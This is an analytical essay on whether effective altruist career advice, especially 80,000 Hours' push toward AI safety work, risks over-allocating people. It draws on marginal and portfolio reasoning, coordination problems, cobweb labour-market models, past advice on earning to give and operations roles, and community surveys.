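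Advice that considers only the next person can also be too cautious when there are increasing returns. A proposed institute might achieve nothing with fewer than 20 staff but produce 100 units of value with 20. If each potential recruit currently produces 2 units elsewhere, no one should join alone, because those 2 units would be lost and nothing gained. But an adviser who can send all 20 together should do so, because they would produce 100 units instead of 40.

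The result changes again if the people who follow the advice are newcomers who would otherwise have worked on none of these causes. In the logarithmic model, starting from 1,000 people in each cause, the first 2,000 newcomers should all go into AI, because an extra person adds more to the total there than elsewhere until AI has 3,000 people. Overshooting also does less harm. If 3,000 newcomers all chose AI, the total would be only about 0.03 below the best possible, because the other causes would still have their original 1,000 people each.

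That is a strong point in favour of advice aimed mainly at students, but it weakens over time because every field loses people and has to replace them. Suppose the community stays at 2,000 people, a tenth of those in each cause leave every year, and all 200 annual recruits go into AI. The other causes would shrink to 500 people in six to seven years and to 161 in about 17, even though nobody had switched causes.

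### One person's choice and an adviser's policy

A person choosing a career adds one worker to one cause, but an adviser who publishes a recommendation redirects everyone who changes course because of it, so the adviser's margin is that whole group. In the logarithmic model, someone deciding whether to move should compare 3/A with 1/B, while the adviser should compare the total value after everyone has responded with the total value if the advice had never appeared.

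Suppose all 1,000 people in the other causes read the advice. If half follow it, the result is ideal, but if nine in ten follow it, the adviser would have done better to say nothing. Even an adviser who knew everything about the importance of AI could not judge the policy without estimating how many readers will act on it.

80,000 Hours accepts the principle. It writes that thinking at the margin is not wrong, but that people in a community must "define the right margin" by considering how others will respond. It recommends a *portfolio approach*, in which people first work out the best distribution of careers for the whole community and then choose careers that move the community towards it. It thought the community was probably still short of that distribution, so the top areas remained the best choice for now. Once the community reached it, marginal returns would be similar across several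 areas.

An adviser also has options that a single worker lacks. A public ranking gives every reader the same answer, but in one-to-one calls an adviser can recommend AI to some people and other causes to the rest, or stop recommending AI after a certain number of calls.

*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, another Forum post, applies the distinction between choice and policy to people who try to change careers. Its example is Alice, a software engineer in her mid-thirties who donates about 10% of her income and has saved enough to spend six months looking for an AI safety job. If she cares a lot about doing the work herself, trying can be rational even though she will probably fail.

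For the field as a whole, one more applicant slightly improves the quality of the people employers can hire. But if the number of jobs is fixed, it also means one more unsuccessful search on average, and the public loses what the unsuccessful applicant would have donated during that time. The best number of applicants is the point at which the expected yearly improvement in hiring from one more applicant no longer exceeds those lost donations. This can be lower than the number who would choose to apply, though it could be very high if a few candidates are far better than everyone else.

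The post concludes that present advice seems to suit neither applicants nor the field. This is hard to establish because, under the post's own model, checking it would require data on success rates and candidate quality that the post says are unavailable. The safer conclusion is that encouragement can be good for each applicant and excessive for the field, and that an adviser without those data can't tell whether this has happened.

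A commenter on the post raised a complication that the two-cause model also leaves out. The commenter donates only to animal welfare but might be better suited to a job in AI safety. If they took such a job, animal welfare could lose a donor even though it never had them as a worker, and a count of workers alone would not include that loss.

### Is the group small enough, and can the advice change in time?

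Defenders answer that far fewer people follow the advice than the AI field needs, and that advisers can revise it as the shortage shrinks.

The first part is fairly convincing for AI itself. 80,000 Hours says it has helped thousands of people form their plans, a large number for a field of fewer than 10,000. Many of those people will have chosen something else, but suppose 2,000 of them joined a field of 10,000. With logarithmic returns, the value of one more person in that field would fall by about 17%, much too little to reverse a threefold advantage.

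The causes that people leave may be far smaller than AI. Suppose AI has 10,000 people, another cause has 100, and one more person still adds three times as much in AI. With logarithmic returns in both, one more person would add the same amount in either cause after only about 66 people had moved to AI. AI would have grown by less than 1%, so its marginal value would hardly have changed. The difference would disappear almost entirely because the smaller cause had lost two-thirds of its workers.

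Keeping the promise to revise the advice depends first on up-to-date measurements, which can be slow to arrive. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* appeared in August 2021 but describes the distribution of money and people in 2019, using estimates made mostly in early 2020, with a warning that the figures were extremely rough. Rethink Priorities raises a related concern about donations, warning that allocations by cause can become outdated as the value of particular projects changes, and that funders may not react quickly enough.

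Revision must also be quick compared with the rate at which people move. Return to the logarithmic model with 1,000 people in each cause, and suppose the adviser withdraws the recommendation as soon as the count shows that 500 have moved. If three years pass between a person's decision and its appearance in the count, more people are already on their way:

- At 50 movers a year, another 150 arrive, and the gain is 0.45 instead of 0.52.
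- At 100 a year, another 300 arrive, and the gain is 0.15.
- At 130 a year, another 390 arrive, and the community ends up 0.30 below where it started.

The adviser could avoid most of this by counting people in training as if they had already entered the field. That requires knowing how many there are and how many will finish. Past recommendations give some evidence on whether advisers notice in time. The format of the advice also matters, because 80,000 Hours can edit its ranking page in an afternoon but can't change copies of its career guide that readers already own.

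Finally, listeners must still be able to change course. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* predicts that the problem will be worse for mid-career professionals than for people starting out, because mid-career professionals give up more when they switch. Even if people who have already moved can't return, an adviser can direct new recruits to other causes, and this may be enough if those causes have kept people who can train them.

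80,000 Hours also encourages members of a community to specialise somewhat more than they would alone, perhaps by spending several extra years on one skill, because a group of experts can achieve more than a group of generalists. That may well be true, but someone who spends those years on a skill useful only in AI safety will find it harder to respond when the advice changes.

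## What happened after earlier recommendations

Defenders of the AI advice rely on 80,000 Hours to notice when a field has filled up and to tell people in time. It has changed course before on two prominent recommendations, earning to give and operations work (finance, hiring, events and office management).

### Earning to give

80,000 Hours was already defending earning to give against critics in 2012. *Our mistakes*, a log the organisation kept until early 2023, describes a conference in San Francisco in August 2014 where many of the attendees, "supposedly the people who know us best", saw 80,000 Hours mainly as an advocate of earning to give. Its staff had always thought that only a minority of people should earn to give. They blamed the misunderstanding partly on press interest in their most memorable idea, but accepted that they could have done much more to correct it.

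In the log, 80,000 Hours admits a related error about replaceability. Some early articles suggested that taking a job at a charity matters little because someone else would otherwise do it, and it was slow to correct this. It worried that some people had turned down jobs at high-impact organisations that they should have accepted.

Meanwhile, the need for money had changed because large funders, especially Open Philanthropy, began moving into the causes 80,000 Hours favoured in 2014. In November 2015, 80,000 Hours changed its message with *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. According to its *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (November 2018), the funders' money created a sudden demand for certain kinds of staff, and the supply of suitable people could not grow as fast. When 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders of effective altruist organisations in 2018, they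 rated their shortage of talent at 2.8 out of 4 and their shortage of funding at 1.5.

The advice changed fairly quickly, within about two years of the new money arriving. 80,000 Hours attributes the shift to a few very large donors and doesn't claim that its readers had filled the need for money themselves, so this was not a case of too many people following a recommendation. The episode is evidence that the organisation will respond to new facts, but it gives little indication of whether it can detect crowding caused by its own advice.

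Readers soon misunderstood the new message. They took "talent gaps" to mean that any talented person could easily find a job, but employers were short of people with particular skills. 80,000 Hours added a warning to the 2015 article in April 2019 that the term had caused confusion. Some readers also concluded that earning to give was no longer worthwhile, although 80,000 Hours still recommended it to people whose skills did not match the shortages. *The career and the community* (2019), an essay first posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that earning to give became "uncool" even though no leading figure had explicitly disparaged it.

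### Operations work

In March 2018, Todd and Duda argued in *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism* that operations roles were among the highest-impact in the community. Their evidence included an August 2017 survey of the community's leaders and interviews with people in the field. One manager valued a good junior operations hire at $300,000 in donations and a good senior one at $5 million.

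The survey evidence was weaker than the article's title suggests. Operations ranked around the middle of the list in 2017 and reached the top only in the next survey, which took place mostly in June 2018, three months after the article. 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) asked 37 leaders which skills their own organisation, and effective altruism as a whole, would need more of over the next five years. Each could pick up to six. The table compares how many people chose each skill with the 2017 figures, which appear in 80,000 Hours' *Operations management in high-impact organisations*, the current version of the operations article.

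| Skill | Own organisation, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 | Whole community, 2017 | Whole community, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10 | 20 | 13 | 21 |
| Management | 15 | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| Generalist research | 20 | 19 | 13 | 14 |
| Government and policy | 6 | 7 | 23 | 23 |
| Machine learning and AI | 9 | 11 | 14 | 19 |
| Web development | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

80,000 Hours noted that the high demand for operations staff was consistent with its article. This is weak confirmation, because the respondents led organisations in the same small community, three of them worked at 80,000 Hours, and many had probably read the article. But several organisations were growing from a handful of staff to 30 or more, and larger teams need more operations work. The survey can't distinguish this need from the article's influence.

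Hiring showed signs of getting easier within months. In November 2018, 80,000 Hours reported that some positions that would have been hard to fill two years earlier now drew so many good applicants that employers could not tell the best ones apart. It did not name the positions.

The clearest early evidence about operations work came from an attempt to train more people for it. In February 2019, Evjen and Ljønes, who ran the group EA Norway, announced plans for a summer camp to improve recruitment, and received a grant for it the following month. They then interviewed and surveyed operations staff. *An update on Operations Camp 2019*, posted that September, lists poorly documented procedures and keeping existing staff as the most pressing problems. Hiring was not among the top five, so they dropped the camp. They later explained that before applying for the grant they had researched the need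 for help with recruitment, but had not compared it with other problems in operations.

80,000 Hours revised its article in 2020. In a note at the top, it said that more people in the community had become interested in operations, partly because of the article, and that employers were finding it easier to hire from outside. Several recent hiring rounds had succeeded, leaving fewer vacancies and more competition for them. 80,000 Hours still considered operations a promising path, but said the need for more people was "somewhat less" than in 2018.

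The 2018 case for operations depended on the belief that staff who did not share the movement's aims usually worked out badly, which made the pool of candidates small. Nathan (2021), in *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations*, written after a year in the field, reported that many organisations had hired successfully from outside the movement. He also pointed out that there were only a few operations jobs each year in a community of more than 10,000 people. He still thought qualified candidates who shared the movement's aims were often scarce.

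Then demand rose again. By the end of 2021 several employers were again struggling to fill operations posts, and 80,000 Hours now says that growth in funding during 2021 and 2022 increased the need. It never fully withdrew the recommendation, but it softened the claim about two years after making it and strengthened it again about two years later. The current version still relies largely on the 2017 survey and carries a warning that some of its information may be out of date.

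### What applicants found

People who responded to talk of a shortage applied for jobs in 2018, before the 2020 note, and many found far more competition than they had expected.

The best-known account is *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, which a pseudonymous applicant posted on the Forum in February 2019. The applicant had ranked 16th among roughly 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. In 12 months they applied for 20 positions, withdrew from three and received no offers. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and the applicant guessed that including the time spent finding and choosing positions would double the total. Employers paid for some of the application time in four of the 20 cases.

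Six of the 20 jobs were in operations or project management, which 80,000 Hours had just described as a bottleneck. The applicant reached the last stage for three of them, and one involved an in-person trial that took 32 hours with preparation and travel. They knew several other people with strong academic records who had applied for at least five positions and been rejected every time. The applicant wrote that if they had known how competitive the jobs were, they would have chosen applications more carefully and explored other careers sooner.

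One commenter under the post did better. They spent at least 220 hours on changing career in 2018, including about 101 on specific applications. They were turned down for several positions but won a summer fellowship and then a place on a research programme at Oxford.

These stories don't prove that the shortage was over. 80,000 Hours points out that a typical hiring process accepts 1–10% of applicants, so most people will be rejected even when an employer badly needs someone. If each of the German applicant's 17 completed applications had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them would fail would still have been about one in six. At 3%, it would have been about 60%. An employer can also be short of one rare combination of skills while turning away many able people who lack it.

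Not all employers agreed that there had been a shortage. One manager who hired operations staff before and after the 2020 note recalled about 50 applications worth reading for a single job around 2018, and was surprised at the time to hear of a bottleneck. That manager's organisations let people work from anywhere, so employers who needed staff in San Francisco or Oxford may have found hiring harder.

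It is also unclear how many applicants were there because of 80,000 Hours. In 2019 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, followed up with some of the people whose most important career changes the organisation had credited to its own work. Some said it had played a much smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that its 2018 evaluation had overstated its impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two, and 80,000 Hours broadly accepted this. That makes it less likely that its advice alone flooded the job market, but it also means the organisation did not know how many people were changing careers because of it.

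The applicants' strongest complaint is that leaders had told the community which staff they wanted, but few employers published how many people applied for each job. *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* suggested that employers publish these numbers. It also advised readers to test their suitability with little effort and keep a backup plan, but this advice came late for people who had begun applying early in 2018.

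### Why shortages turn into gluts

Economists have a simple model of what can go wrong when people choose an occupation based on today's shortage. Suppose training takes three years, and the value of one more recruit to a field each year is 100 minus the number of recruits who arrive that year. The number of people who start training each year is 0.8 times the value they see when they choose. If only 20 recruits arrive in the first year, the field develops as follows.

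| Year | Recruits arriving | Value of one more recruit | People who start training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 36 | 29 |
| 6 | 29 | 71 | 57 |
| 9 | 57 | 43 | 34 |
| 12 | 34 | 66 | 52 |

The 64 people who start training in year 0 expect the value to be 80, but it is 36 when they arrive. Their disappointment puts others off, and three years later there is another shortage. In this example the swings shrink over time, and the field settles at about 44 recruits a year. If each point of value attracted more than one person, the swings would grow. Economists call this a *cobweb model* because the path looks like a cobweb on a graph of supply and demand.

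The cycle depends on people assuming that present conditions will continue. If everyone in year 0 knew how many others were about to start training, about 44 would start, and the value would be about 56 when they arrived. There would still be a three-year delay but no glut.

Labour economists have long disputed whether real students behave like those in the table. In *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976), Richard Freeman studied the American engineering market from the late 1940s to the early 1970s. In his model, starting salaries affected how many students enrolled in engineering, enrolments determined how many graduated about four years later, and the number of graduates affected starting salaries. Freeman found that enrolments responded strongly to salaries and that large graduating classes pushed salaries down. Together, these effects produce the alternating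 shortages and gluts of a cobweb.

In *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004), by contrast, Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen found no evidence that students systematically made the short-sighted mistake in the cobweb model. They also used several decades of American data on engineers' pay, numbers and new entrants, but in their model students compare the earnings they expect over a whole career in engineering with those in other occupations. They found that entry was very sensitive to career prospects. Engineering could still go through booms and busts, because demand shifted with things such as research and defence spending, and the number of engineers took time to adjust.

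It is hard to tell from enrolment figures alone which of the two studies is right. High pay today is often a sign of high pay in a few years, so students who look ahead will also enrol in greater numbers when salaries rise. The crucial question is whether they allow for predictable changes, such as a large class already on its way to graduation. Ryoo and Rosen's results suggest that engineering students did, at least well enough to avoid repeated errors in the same direction.

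That is encouraging for defenders of the AI advice, because it means a field with a training delay won't necessarily end up with too many workers. But engineering students could rely on published salaries and long experience of the profession. Readers of the 2018 survey could see how many leaders wanted operations staff, but not how many other readers were preparing to apply.

Pay was also a poor guide in the effective altruist job market. Universities set salaries at some of the research institutes, and many employers were reluctant to raise pay for one new recruit because fairness might require raising it for everyone. In an ordinary market, a glut of applicants tends to hold down pay, which discourages others from applying. *The career and the community* describes nearly the opposite. Each organisation encourages as many people as possible to apply, the competition makes the jobs more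 prestigious, and newcomers infer from the number of applicants that the jobs are worth having.

Operations is an imperfect example of a cobweb, because much of the work requires no long training and people could respond by applying straight away. Too many people may have applied in 2018, each spending weeks or months on the attempt. An overshoot would do more harm in a field where people spend years on a specialised degree before they learn whether anyone needs them.

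### Asking about the next five years

Defenders can reply that advisers already look ahead. In *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that shortages can change quickly and that employers often describe their needs over the next year or so, whereas someone building skills should think about the next 5 to 20 years. For this reason, its 2018 survey asked about a five-year period. *The career and the community* similarly distinguishes present constraints from those in 10 to 20 years.

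Asking about future needs is clearly better than asking about current vacancies, but the operations forecast shows that even a correct answer may help little. The leaders were looking ahead to mid-2023, and they may well have been right that they would need more operations staff over the five years as a whole. But demand was high at first, eased by 2020, and rose again by the end of 2021, so someone who took two years to prepare would have arrived when vacancies were scarce.

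Demand for other skills has changed too. In 2016 there was significant demand for web developers, but by 2018 only six respondents listed web development as a need at their own organisation and none listed it for the community. In a 2020 podcast, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours said that effective altruism had first needed money, then talented people, and by 2020 needed specialist skills and the management to train people. 80,000 Hours presented these as stages that other social movements may also go through. If so, some changes in demand could be predictable, but nobody had used the sequence to forecast when the need for a particular skill would end.

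The surveys also had weaknesses as forecasts. Many respondents answered quickly, and 80,000 Hours warned that the results often reflected gut reactions. Half the respondents to one question said they would give up two suitable recruits in two years' time to keep their latest one, which suggests that they gave heavy weight to immediate needs. 80,000 Hours later said it should have been more sceptical of such figures, partly because it had given too little thought to the time senior staff spend hiring and managing new people.

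The survey covered what organisations would need, but not how readers would respond once 80,000 Hours published the answers, which even a careful leader would have found hard to forecast. An adviser who counts the people already in training would also need to ask each employer how many recruits it expects to want in three years.

The samples remain small. Moss and Sleegers (2025), in *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, report on 25 people who attended a meeting of community leaders in 2024. A shorter version of the survey, sent to other organisations, drew seven responses. Surveys this small can show which skills several employers want, but they can't measure how many more people a field could absorb.

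### Correcting advice after people have acted on it

Even when advisers learn that their advice was wrong, they may not be able to help people already following it. For example, at the start of 2018, leading people in AI safety told 80,000 Hours that anyone who wanted to become a researcher should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. 80,000 Hours later settled on the top ten, though it remained unsure. Some people it had advised in 2017 were by then following outdated recommendations, but 80,000 Hours was not confident enough in the new ones to tell them to switch. Most were doing graduate study in machine learning, which also prepared them for engineering, AI policy or earning to give.

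Old articles cause a simpler kind of delay. At the end of 2018 the organisation had hundreds of pages of old content and the equivalent of two full-time staff working on content, one of them mostly on the podcast. An article on building career skills continued to misrepresent the organisation's views for about a year before anyone added a note.

An adviser who sees the problem may also hold back for fear that readers will overreact. In early 2020 a staff member informally polled several highly engaged members of the community and compared their answers with the views of 80,000 Hours staff. The members thought 80,000 Hours wanted about twice as much of the community's labour to go to AI as its staff actually did. They also overestimated, by a factor of two to five, how highly it valued AI careers relative to other work on the long-term future.

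80,000 Hours decided against publishing an article saying that most effective altruists should not work on AI, because a similar article about earning to give had "created a much stronger meme than we intended" and because it still considered AI the top problem. It chose gentler corrective measures instead, such as publishing longer lists of other problems and careers. By July 2022, it thought its recent content had probably overcorrected and understated the priority it gave to AI.

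## Separately best choices that add up to a worse result

Most of the problems discussed so far come from poor information, such as an adviser's outdated count or applicants not knowing how many others are applying. But a group can also do worse than it could when all its members have the facts right and each makes the best choice open to them. This problem is harder to answer with the marginal reply, because a critic can raise it while accepting that the advice to each person is correct.

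### A case with two people

Allan Gibbard described such a case in 1965, and Donald Regan discussed it at length in a 1980 book. Both presented it as a challenge to act-utilitarianism, the view that each person should do whatever produces the best outcome. Dietz (2019) applies it to effective altruism in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*. Two people, here called Priya and Sam, each choose between two actions, A and B, and care only about the total good they do. The numbers are one example of the pattern.

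| | Sam does A | Sam does B |
|---|---|---|
| Priya does A | Second-best (6) | Bad (0) |
| Priya does B | Bad (0) | Best (10) |

Suppose Priya and Sam both do A. If only one of them switched to B, the total would fall from 6 to 0. So each is doing the most good possible given the other's choice, yet together they produce 6 when they could have produced 10.

Regan also argued that once a group reaches the best joint outcome, no member can improve the result by changing course alone. If both people do B, neither can do better alone, because no joint outcome is better than the best one. So when nobody can do more good by changing course alone, the group may have found the best arrangement, or it may be stuck in a worse one.

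Priya's best choice depends on what she expects Sam to do. If she gives a probability p to Sam doing B, the expected value of B is 10p and that of A is 6(1 − p), so B is better if p is above 37.5%. She and Sam already want the same outcome, so they only need enough confidence in each other. This problem is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does.

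### Does effective altruism need group obligations?

Dietz was responding to Brian Berkey, who had defended effective altruism against critics who say it neglects political and economic reform. Berkey argued that effective altruism can already recommend working on a valuable reform if a person's efforts would help to bring it about. If they would not, because too few others will join in, he argued that it is unreasonable to ask the person to spend resources on the reform when those resources could help someone else now.

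Dietz replies with an example of two donors. Each donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people, lifts one person out of poverty. If both donors instead support a group that lobbies against immigration restrictions, it will succeed and millions will escape poverty. If only one donor supports the group, that donation achieves nothing. When both give to GiveDirectly, each does the most good possible given the other's choice, and Berkey's defence gives no grounds for criticising either, even though together they have helped two people instead of millions.

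Dietz concludes that effective altruism is incomplete but not mistaken. Each person should still do the most good they can, but the group also has its own obligation to do the most good it can together. Members can act on this obligation through *team reasoning*, in which a person asks what the group should do and then does their part. They can do so cautiously, doing their part only if they expect the others to do theirs.

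Well-informed donors are less likely to end up with the worse result than the example suggests. Suppose the reform would lift two million people out of poverty. A donor who backs the campaign alone gives up the chance to help one person, so backing it has the higher expected value if the chance that the other donor will back it too is greater than one in two million. A donor would therefore have to be almost certain that the other would refuse before refusing as well. The problem is more realistic for a campaign that needs tens of thousands of supporters, because the chance that one more person will decide the result may be tiny.

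Dietz leaves open whether the movement has missed such an opportunity. When he wrote, members of Giving What We Can, an effective altruist organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income, had donated about $25 million. They might have done more good by spending it to oppose Brexit or Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, but Dietz notes that Hillary Clinton lost despite outspending Trump by about $370 million. He also gives a reason to expect effective altruists to miss such opportunities in future: they look for neglected causes, and political campaigns tend to attract a lot of attention. 80,000 Hours uses neglectedness to rank problems, so the same concern applies to its career advice.

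Berkey (2019), in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, answers that Dietz has misinterpreted the other critics, who seem to think their arguments show that effective altruism is wrong about what individuals should do. Berkey also argues that the movement is not incomplete in the way Dietz claims. Regan and the philosopher Robert Goodin hold that individuals must already be willing to cooperate, and in particular to pool resources, with others committed to doing good. If they are right, the movement can require cooperation without deciding whether groups have obligations.

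The philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts the "coordination" claim that some of the best ways of doing good require several individuals to coordinate deliberately. But she rejects the "collectivist" claim that people who want to do good must think of groups as agents in their own right.

A critic of career advice needs only the coordination claim. Dietz's two donors could solve their problem with a phone call, whether or not the pair counts as an agent. Likewise, a critic doesn't have to believe that the readers of 80,000 Hours have duties as a group to say that they would do more good if they coordinated their careers.

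### When careers have this structure

Diminishing returns alone don't leave a community stuck with a second-best arrangement. In the soup kitchen, any one of the five cooks could fix the overcrowding by driving the van instead. More generally, suppose everyone is equally suited to every job, returns diminish in every cause, and work in one cause doesn't affect the value of work in another. Then if moving any one person wouldn't improve a distribution, no other distribution is better.

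Under these assumptions, people who choose one at a time with up-to-date information will reach the best total allocation without anyone planning it, which is a strong point in favour of the marginal reply.

The argument fails when the value of one person's work depends on whether others do the same work. Suppose a community's only nuclear risk group has five members who together produce 30 units of value a year, but any fewer would produce nothing. In AI, each would produce 4 units. While the group is intact, nobody should leave, because the community would lose 30 units to gain 4. But if two members leave for AI by mistake, the other three should follow, since they now produce nothing where they are.

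All five then work in AI and produce 20 units a year. An adviser would be right to tell any one of them not to go back to nuclear risk, because one person alone would achieve nothing there. But if all five went back together, they would produce 30 units a year, so the community loses 10 units a year when each of them follows the advice.

Few real organisations collapse as suddenly as this, and most can replace people who leave. Critics are more likely to find the problem in a small cause with one or two teams than in a large one. Differences in ability can also cause it, since two people may each be in the wrong job even though neither would do more good by moving unless the other moved too.

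*The value of coordination*, an article that 80,000 Hours published in 2016 and has since replaced, considers whether choosing causes has this structure. It uses the *stag hunt*, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only rabbits alone. The article suggests that such situations are rare in practice because hunters who can talk to each other will both go for the stag. It says a greater danger is that nobody will know the stag exists, and recommends more research into large-scale changes.

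That is reasonable for two hunters, but agreement is harder for thousands of readers who have never met. Each of them needs to know that enough others will move at the same time. In its newer article on coordination, 80,000 Hours says that escaping some coordination failures requires this *common knowledge*. A ranking of where the next person should go cannot provide it, but an adviser with a large audience is well placed to do so in other ways. For example, it could collect promises from people who would join a new institute if enough others did, and tell them to go ahead once 20 people have signed up.

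### Choosing the right margin

80,000 Hours itself makes a related criticism. It warns against single-player thinking and tells people to use "the right margin", which takes into account how others will respond.

The value of taking a job shows how much those responses can matter. Suppose Amy and Bob are equally good candidates for an AI policy job worth 100 units. If Amy turns it down, Bob will take it. If she accepts, he will take another job, worth 60 units, that nobody else would have filled. There are three ways to calculate the good that Amy does by accepting:

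- **Ignoring what would have happened otherwise:** 100 units.
- **Single-player thinking:** 100 − 100 = 0, because Bob would have done the job anyway.
- **Counting the response:** 100 − 100 + 60 = 60, because Amy has freed Bob to do something else.

The last calculation follows a formula from 80,000 Hours. Amy should compare the 60 units with the good she could do in her own next-best job. If Bob did not share her aims and would otherwise do something she considered worthless, the last term would be zero and the single-player answer would be right. So the correct margin depends on who else is involved and what they care about.

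For a whole community, 80,000 Hours recommends the portfolio approach, which has three steps:

1. List the best opportunities open to the community as a whole, meaning everything good enough to clear a common "community bar".
2. Work out the distribution of people across those opportunities that would do the most good.
3. Consider what you can do over the coming years to move the community towards that distribution.

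Someone using single-player thinking predicts what everyone else will do and fills the best remaining gap. The portfolio approach also considers moving people who already have jobs. 80,000 Hours accepts that many worthwhile swaps will never happen, so it treats real communities as somewhere between fully responsive and fixed.

The second step is by far the hardest, and the article offers only its rough split, with 40% of people in the most effective area, 23% in the next one or two and the rest spread more widely. Spreading out helps partly because someone who explores a neglected area can tell the whole community what they find, and the discovery may be worth far more than their own later work. 80,000 Hours suggests putting between 5% and 30% of resources into gaining this kind of information. It also argues that expertise takes years to build, and that members should sometimes compromise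 with people who have other priorities.

Disagreement about priorities would spread people even more widely. The split's assumption that every area can absorb a similar number of people is also probably false. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours says that returns probably diminish much faster in AI safety than in global health, so the community might do best to put most of its resources into global health even if AI safety started out much more effective. 80,000 Hours did not think this was the case, but the footnote shows that the order of a ranking does not determine what share of resources each area should get.

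It is also hard to decide what counts as one area. 80,000 Hours now groups three kinds of danger under advanced AI. Under the rough split, these together get 40% of the community if they count as one area, and 63% if they count as three and happen to be the top three.

### What a target does to the marginal reply

The portfolio approach still ends with marginal advice, since its third step is about what one person should do next. But that advice depends on the second step, a claim about total allocation. On this approach, "the next person should go into AI" is good general advice only while AI has less than its ideal share of the community.

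A defender who accepts a target can't call the total irrelevant when a critic says that AI already has too large a share of the community, because the critic is then disputing a premise of the advice.

Some defenders may prefer not to set a target. They can recommend AI for as long as one more person adds more there than elsewhere, which works well if returns diminish smoothly and the adviser's information is current. But in the nuclear-risk example, one more person always adds more in AI, and the total is still too low. The adviser can find that loss only by comparing whole arrangements of people across fields.

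Defenders can also accept a target and argue, as 80,000 Hours does, that the community probably hasn't reached its best distribution yet. This is a good defence if the figures support it.

### How far the community was from its target

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours published the most detailed comparison in 2021, using 2019 figures. He estimated that the community spent about $416 million a year, 10% of it on AI and 44% on global health. Among its most engaged members, 18% worked on AI and 6% on global poverty. To combine money and people, he assumed that a year of someone's work was worth $100,000.

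Todd compared the result with the ideal shares suggested by people at a 2020 meeting of community leaders. The last column of the table comes from 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, whom Rethink Priorities and two other organisations surveyed.

| Cause | Estimated actual share, 2019 | Leaders' ideal share, 2020 | Leaders' ideal share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 13% | 28% | 27% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | 9% | 16% |
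| Animal welfare | 12% | 8% | 15% (farm animals only) |
| Biosecurity | 8% | 9% | 8% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the 2024 question covered only financial resources. Still, on the 2019 figures, AI had less than half the share that leaders wanted. A critic who said then that the movement had already put too much into AI would have had to argue that the leaders' target was too high.

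Todd warned that his value for a year's work could be off by a factor of ten. That matters less for AI than for global health. AI's share would have been about 10% at $10,000 a year and about 17% at $1 million, both below 28%. Global health's share would have fallen from about 42% to 11% over the same range. The apparent excess in global health therefore depends heavily on how one values people's time, because global health had a much larger share of the community's money than of its workers.

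AI had the largest gap in percentage points, but "broad longtermist" work, such as improving how institutions make decisions, had the largest proportional gap. It received at most 1% of resources, and leaders wanted it to receive 9%. Todd called this the most pressing gap. So the comparison supported more work on AI, but it did not imply that AI was the best place for every additional person.

Todd hoped that other causes would grow to restore the balance, without necessarily taking anything away from global health. He advised anyone unsure whether to work on global health or one of the underfilled areas to choose the underfilled area by default.

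### Who decides what is ideal?

The reliability of a target taken from a survey depends on who answered. The 2020 shares were very similar to those in a 2019 survey for the Leaders Forum, an annual invitation-only meeting. One reader commenting on *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis* estimated that about half the 2019 respondents were in London and 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area. Organisations focused on global poverty seemed largely absent. The reader pointed out that a call to devote about 30% of resources to AI means something very different if the survey left out people who favour other causes.

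The staff member who published the survey agreed that the event "did skew longtermist", said that participants had probably answered very quickly, and "wouldn't put much stock in the cause-area data". In 2024, a commenter on the Forum version of Todd's article, *How are resources in EA allocated across issues*, made a similar complaint, writing that using leaders' opinions to define the ideal "hasn't really aged well". The same commenter said the evidence contradicted the popular criticism that money once went to bednets and now all goes to AI safety.

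The 2024 answers have similar limits. The organisers chose those attendees partly for their work on branding and funding, and gave them half an hour for the whole survey. Their answers for AI averaged 27% but ranged from about 5% to 45%. If AI had 20% of the community's resources, some of these leaders would think it had far too much and others would think it had less than half of what it needed. Leaders in 2024 wanted about the same share for AI as in the 2019 survey, but more for global health (16%, up from 11%) and farm animals (15%, up from 10%).

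Ordinary members wanted a smaller share of resources for longtermist causes than leaders did. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, analysed roughly 1,850 responses from the community. On average, respondents wanted about 35% of resources to go to longtermist causes, which include AI and other catastrophic risks, while the leaders at the 2024 forum wanted 45%. Survey respondents wanted about 37% for near-term work that helps people and 24% for near-term work that helps animals.

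More engaged members' allocations were closer to the leaders'. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* gives their average allocation as 38.9% for longtermist causes, 29.6% for near-term human causes and 26.1% for animals. Less engaged members gave longtermist causes about 30%. One explanation is that people learn more about AI as they become involved. Another is that people who care less about AI are less likely to stay, in which case the preferences of the most engaged partly reflect the community's existing focus. The survey can't show which explanation is right.

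These averages reflect informed opinions about the second step of the portfolio approach, and they put AI's ideal share well below half. They don't estimate which distribution would do the most good. That would require knowing how quickly the value of adding another person falls in each cause, and respondents gave only percentages.

### Is the community still short?

The later surveys asked what share AI should have but didn't measure its current share. Todd's comparison describes 2019, so it can't show that the community is still short of its target.

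The number of people needed to close the gap was also quite small. Todd's table has about 430 highly engaged members working on AI out of about 2,360. If every new member had gone into AI and nobody had left any cause, about 320 recruits would have raised AI to 28% of the community's people, and about 855 would have raised it to the 40% in 80,000 Hours' rough split. A few years of recruitment could have added that many. But other causes may have grown too, and the leaders were thinking about money as well as people.

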